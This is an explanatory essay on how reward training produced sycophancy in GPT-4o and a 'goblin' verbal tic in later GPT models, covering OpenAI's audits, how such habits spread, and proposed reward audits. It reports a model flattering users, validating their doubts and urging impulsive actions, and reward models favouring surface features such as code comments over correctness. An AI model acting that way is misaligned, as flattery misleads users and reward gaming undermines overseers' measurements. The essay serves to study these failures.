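On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model praised virtually any idea a user proposed, however impractical or harmful. Researchers call such excessive praise and agreement sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

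OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison found that explanation "relatively thin", but compared the longer second statement to a good postmortem of a service outage.

In the second account, OpenAI says it trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and how much users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

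A simple example shows how that could happen. Suppose training uses two rewards:

combined reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward

Suppose also that the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.1 lower than a plain one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.3 higher. Flattery then raises the combined reward when w exceeds 0.25. If 10% of answers are flattering at the start and β is 0.05, the tilting formula from the first section would lower that rate to 7% when w is 0.2 and raise it to 27% when w is 0.4. Two changes that each moved 0.2 of the weight to user feedback would therefore look harmless when tested separately but would nearly triple the rate of flattery when combined.

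(The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights. But it does test many adjustments separately before combining them, and it says that each of the April changes had looked beneficial on its own.)

On the role of raters, OpenAI says only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. Research on older models supports this. Sharma, Tong and others, cited in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that answers matching a user's stated view often earned higher preference ratings.

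The evidence that the thumbs reward caused the flattery is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published results from a training run without this reward. Returning to the earlier model removed all the changes at once, so it could not show which ones caused the flattery.

### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. General benchmarks can easily miss this kind of problem. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

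The company also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But these tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI was therefore judging the update partly by the signal it had been trained on, and could expect a good result whether or not the answers had improved.

The only warning came from expert testers. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

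By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also announced several changes to its process:

- Problems of behaviour and personality can now block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
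- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- User feedback will be weighted towards long-term satisfaction.

Other developers also measure sycophancy. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic ran about 4,000 automated investigations each on Claude Opus 5.5 and its predecessor, Opus 5. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 and Opus 5 scored 1.77. Such tests detect only habits that someone has thought to look for, and nobody had a test for references to goblins.

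### "Goblin" and the Nerdy personality

The second case, stray goblins in metaphors, is closer to pure style than flattery, which can change what a model endorses. The goblins are an example of what Wu and colleagues call a verbal tic, an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the answer needs.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before the launch, and it was not especially alarmed at the time.

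The words became still more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Users of ChatGPT could choose a personality for it, and one of these, "Nerdy", had a system prompt asking for an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published part of the prompt does not mention creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as frequent with this personality as without it:

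(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

A request for playful language could explain some of this, but not easily why the word became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore suspected the training that taught models to follow a chosen personality.

### Auditing a reward for a word

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that the model had written during reinforcement learning. The audit amounts to four steps:

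1. Collect the outputs that the model wrote for the same task.
2. Separate those that contain "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that don't.
3. Subtract the second group's average score under a given reward from the first group's. A positive difference, or uplift, means that the reward favoured outputs with the word.
4. Repeat this for other tasks, datasets and rewards.

Comparing outputs within a task matters because the word "goblin" is more likely to appear in some tasks than in others. Answers about folklore will mention goblins more often than answers about tax, and if folklore answers also happened to score higher, a comparison across tasks would wrongly suggest that the word raised the scores.

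The reward that OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward with no bias either way would show a positive uplift in about half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce this percentage is 21, with 16 of them positive. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, so the pattern is probably real. This percentage does not measure the size of the uplift.

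Nor does the audit show that the reward gave credit to the word itself. It may have favoured playful outputs, which also happened to contain more goblins. For training, this makes less difference than one might expect. Under the tilting formula,

new odds of the word = starting odds × (average of exp(r/β) in outputs with the word ÷ average of exp(r/β) in outputs without it)

so a word becomes more common whenever it tends to appear in outputs that score well. Suppose that playful outputs earn 0.2 more than others, that β is 0.1, and that 90% of outputs with "goblin" are playful, compared with 30% of the rest. The odds of "goblin" would then rise by a factor of 2.3, even though the reward gave the word no credit at all.

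The distinction matters more for repairing the reward. A developer can correct for the word if the word itself raises the score, but has to decide how much playfulness to reward if the word only accompanies playfulness. Developers can test which is happening by adding or removing the feature and scoring the answer again, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and lists.

*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) applies this kind of test to a public reward model and 353 programming problems. Adding comments cannot affect whether a program passes its tests, yet it raised the score by 0.083 for correct programs and by 0.154 for buggy ones. In one case, a buggy program with comments outscored a correct one without them. Comments make code easier to follow, so rewarding them isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is a problem if the score is supposed to measure correctness.

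OpenAI's audit also depended on knowing which word to check. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes a method that works without knowing what to look for. It pairs answers that score almost equally on a "gold" reward, which represents true quality, but very differently on the reward being examined. A language model then lists the features that one answer has and the other lacks. From 228 pairs, it produced 2,369 descriptions, which the researchers sorted into 25 groups. Matching for quality was necessary because differences in quality dominated the groups in a pilot without it. This method might have found the creatures before any employee noticed them.

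### The spread to other answers

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common without the prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked mentions during training in outputs with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both. Because mentions were much rarer without the prompt, the increase there amounted to far fewer additional mentions.

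This is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the condition where OpenAI rewarded it. The same model writes in every personality, so an update that makes a metaphor more likely in one can make it more likely in the others. The evidence also supports an earlier conjecture that a style raters liked in answers to questions could spread to dialogue and stories. It would be stronger if OpenAI had repeated the training without the Nerdy reward, because another reward could have raised the rate in both conditions.

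### The loop through training examples

A second route does not depend on this kind of spread. It runs through SFT, and OpenAI describes it as a loop in five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the outputs that the model writes during training.
4. The developer uses some of those outputs for SFT.
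5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

Open models can acquire a style from other models' answers in the same way, but here the habit came from the same company's earlier models. If each model started at the previous model's final rate, and each round of training multiplied the odds by 2.3 as in the example above, a word found in 1 of 1,000 answers would appear in about 12 of 1,000 after three rounds. In practice, developers filter and mix their examples, so the growth may not be this regular.

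When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### The fixes and GPT-5.5

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. If the users who had chosen Nerdy then saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, the figures above imply a drop of about two-thirds. Retiring the personality changed the prompts but not the model. To keep the habit out of later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out training examples containing creature words.

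These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. The SFT examples are a plausible reason. But OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 was also trained on the Nerdy reward, so it's unclear how much the examples contributed on their own.

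Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who liked the goblins.

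### Whose taste the Nerdy reward recorded

OpenAI has not published what the Nerdy reward consisted of. If it was a reward model fitted to people's choices, raters may have liked the creatures. If it was an LLM judge that checked each output against the description of the personality, the reward could have favored answers with goblins even if no person preferred them. The case is therefore strong evidence for the reward link and fairly strong evidence for the optimization link, but it doesn't establish what human raters preferred.

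Juzek and Ward studied "delve" and similar words by asking people which abstracts they preferred, without access to the rewards. OpenAI could examine its rewards directly, but it published nothing about people's preferences. It also did not report how often the words appeared in absolute terms, how large the uplift was, or where the first uses of "goblin" came from.

### Searching for a reward for authority

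The user-feedback reward made ChatGPT warmer and more agreeable, and the Nerdy reward made it more playful, under a prompt that instructed it to undercut pretension. Neither reward pushed it towards an authoritative style. How optimization changes a model's style evidently depends on which outputs the reward scores highly.

Wu and colleagues summarize experiments by Cheng, Lee and others with 2,405 people, who gave higher preference and trust ratings to assistants that validated their conduct. This validation also made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict. Flattery may therefore increase trust in a chatbot without making it sound like an expert, and a test of the reader link that looked only at formal prose would miss this effect.

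OpenAI's audit would need little change to look for a reward that favours confidence. The main difficulty is that models tend to be right more often when they sound sure, so a reward for correct answers would also appear to favour confident ones. The comparison should therefore hold correctness fixed, for example by using only wrong answers to the same question:

uplift = average reward of wrong answers without hedges − average reward of wrong answers with hedges

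A positive result would mean that the reward is higher for confident answers even when the confidence is misplaced. Zhou and colleagues, and Leng and colleagues, found that public reward models score confident versions of an answer higher, but they used artificial wording or added scores. A developer could run the comparison with its own rewards and sentences its model writes. To test for learned vocabulary, it could use the same procedure with "nuanced" or "underscore" in place of "goblin".

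No developer seems to have published such an audit of confident or scholarly wording. Announcements about style usually describe the intended result instead. Wu and colleagues note, for instance, that OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Sol and Luna addresses stock terms and awkward phrasing through selected examples, which don't show how often either occurs.

The closest comparable account concerns the dense, technical wording that users disliked in several Claude models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude blamed the rewards. Models after Opus 4.6 had more training in mathematics and code, and they practised writing technical explanations for other AI models. An AI model can keep far more in working memory than a person can, so wording that suits it seems overloaded to people. The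 engineer said that developers must counteract this by rewarding concise, readable explanations, and that Opus 5.5 had a better balance.

This fits the suggestion by Clark and colleagues that compressed prose comes from pressures other than human feedback. Anthropic also reports that the reasoning text of Mythos 5, which the model does not write mainly for human readers, is denser and contains more jargon than that of earlier models. Opus 5.5 writes somewhat more like people than Opus 5 does. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 matched topics. On a measure of how far a model's overall word use differs from people's, Opus 5 scored 0.064 and Opus 5.5 0.052. However, 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns were still at least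 twice as common in Opus 5.5's articles as in the human ones.

If the engineer is right, some of Claude's expert-sounding prose came from rewarding explanations that other models could follow, and jargon could spread even if nobody liked it. But the report doesn't compare rewards as OpenAI did for goblins, so this explanation remains the informed opinion of someone who was in a position to check.
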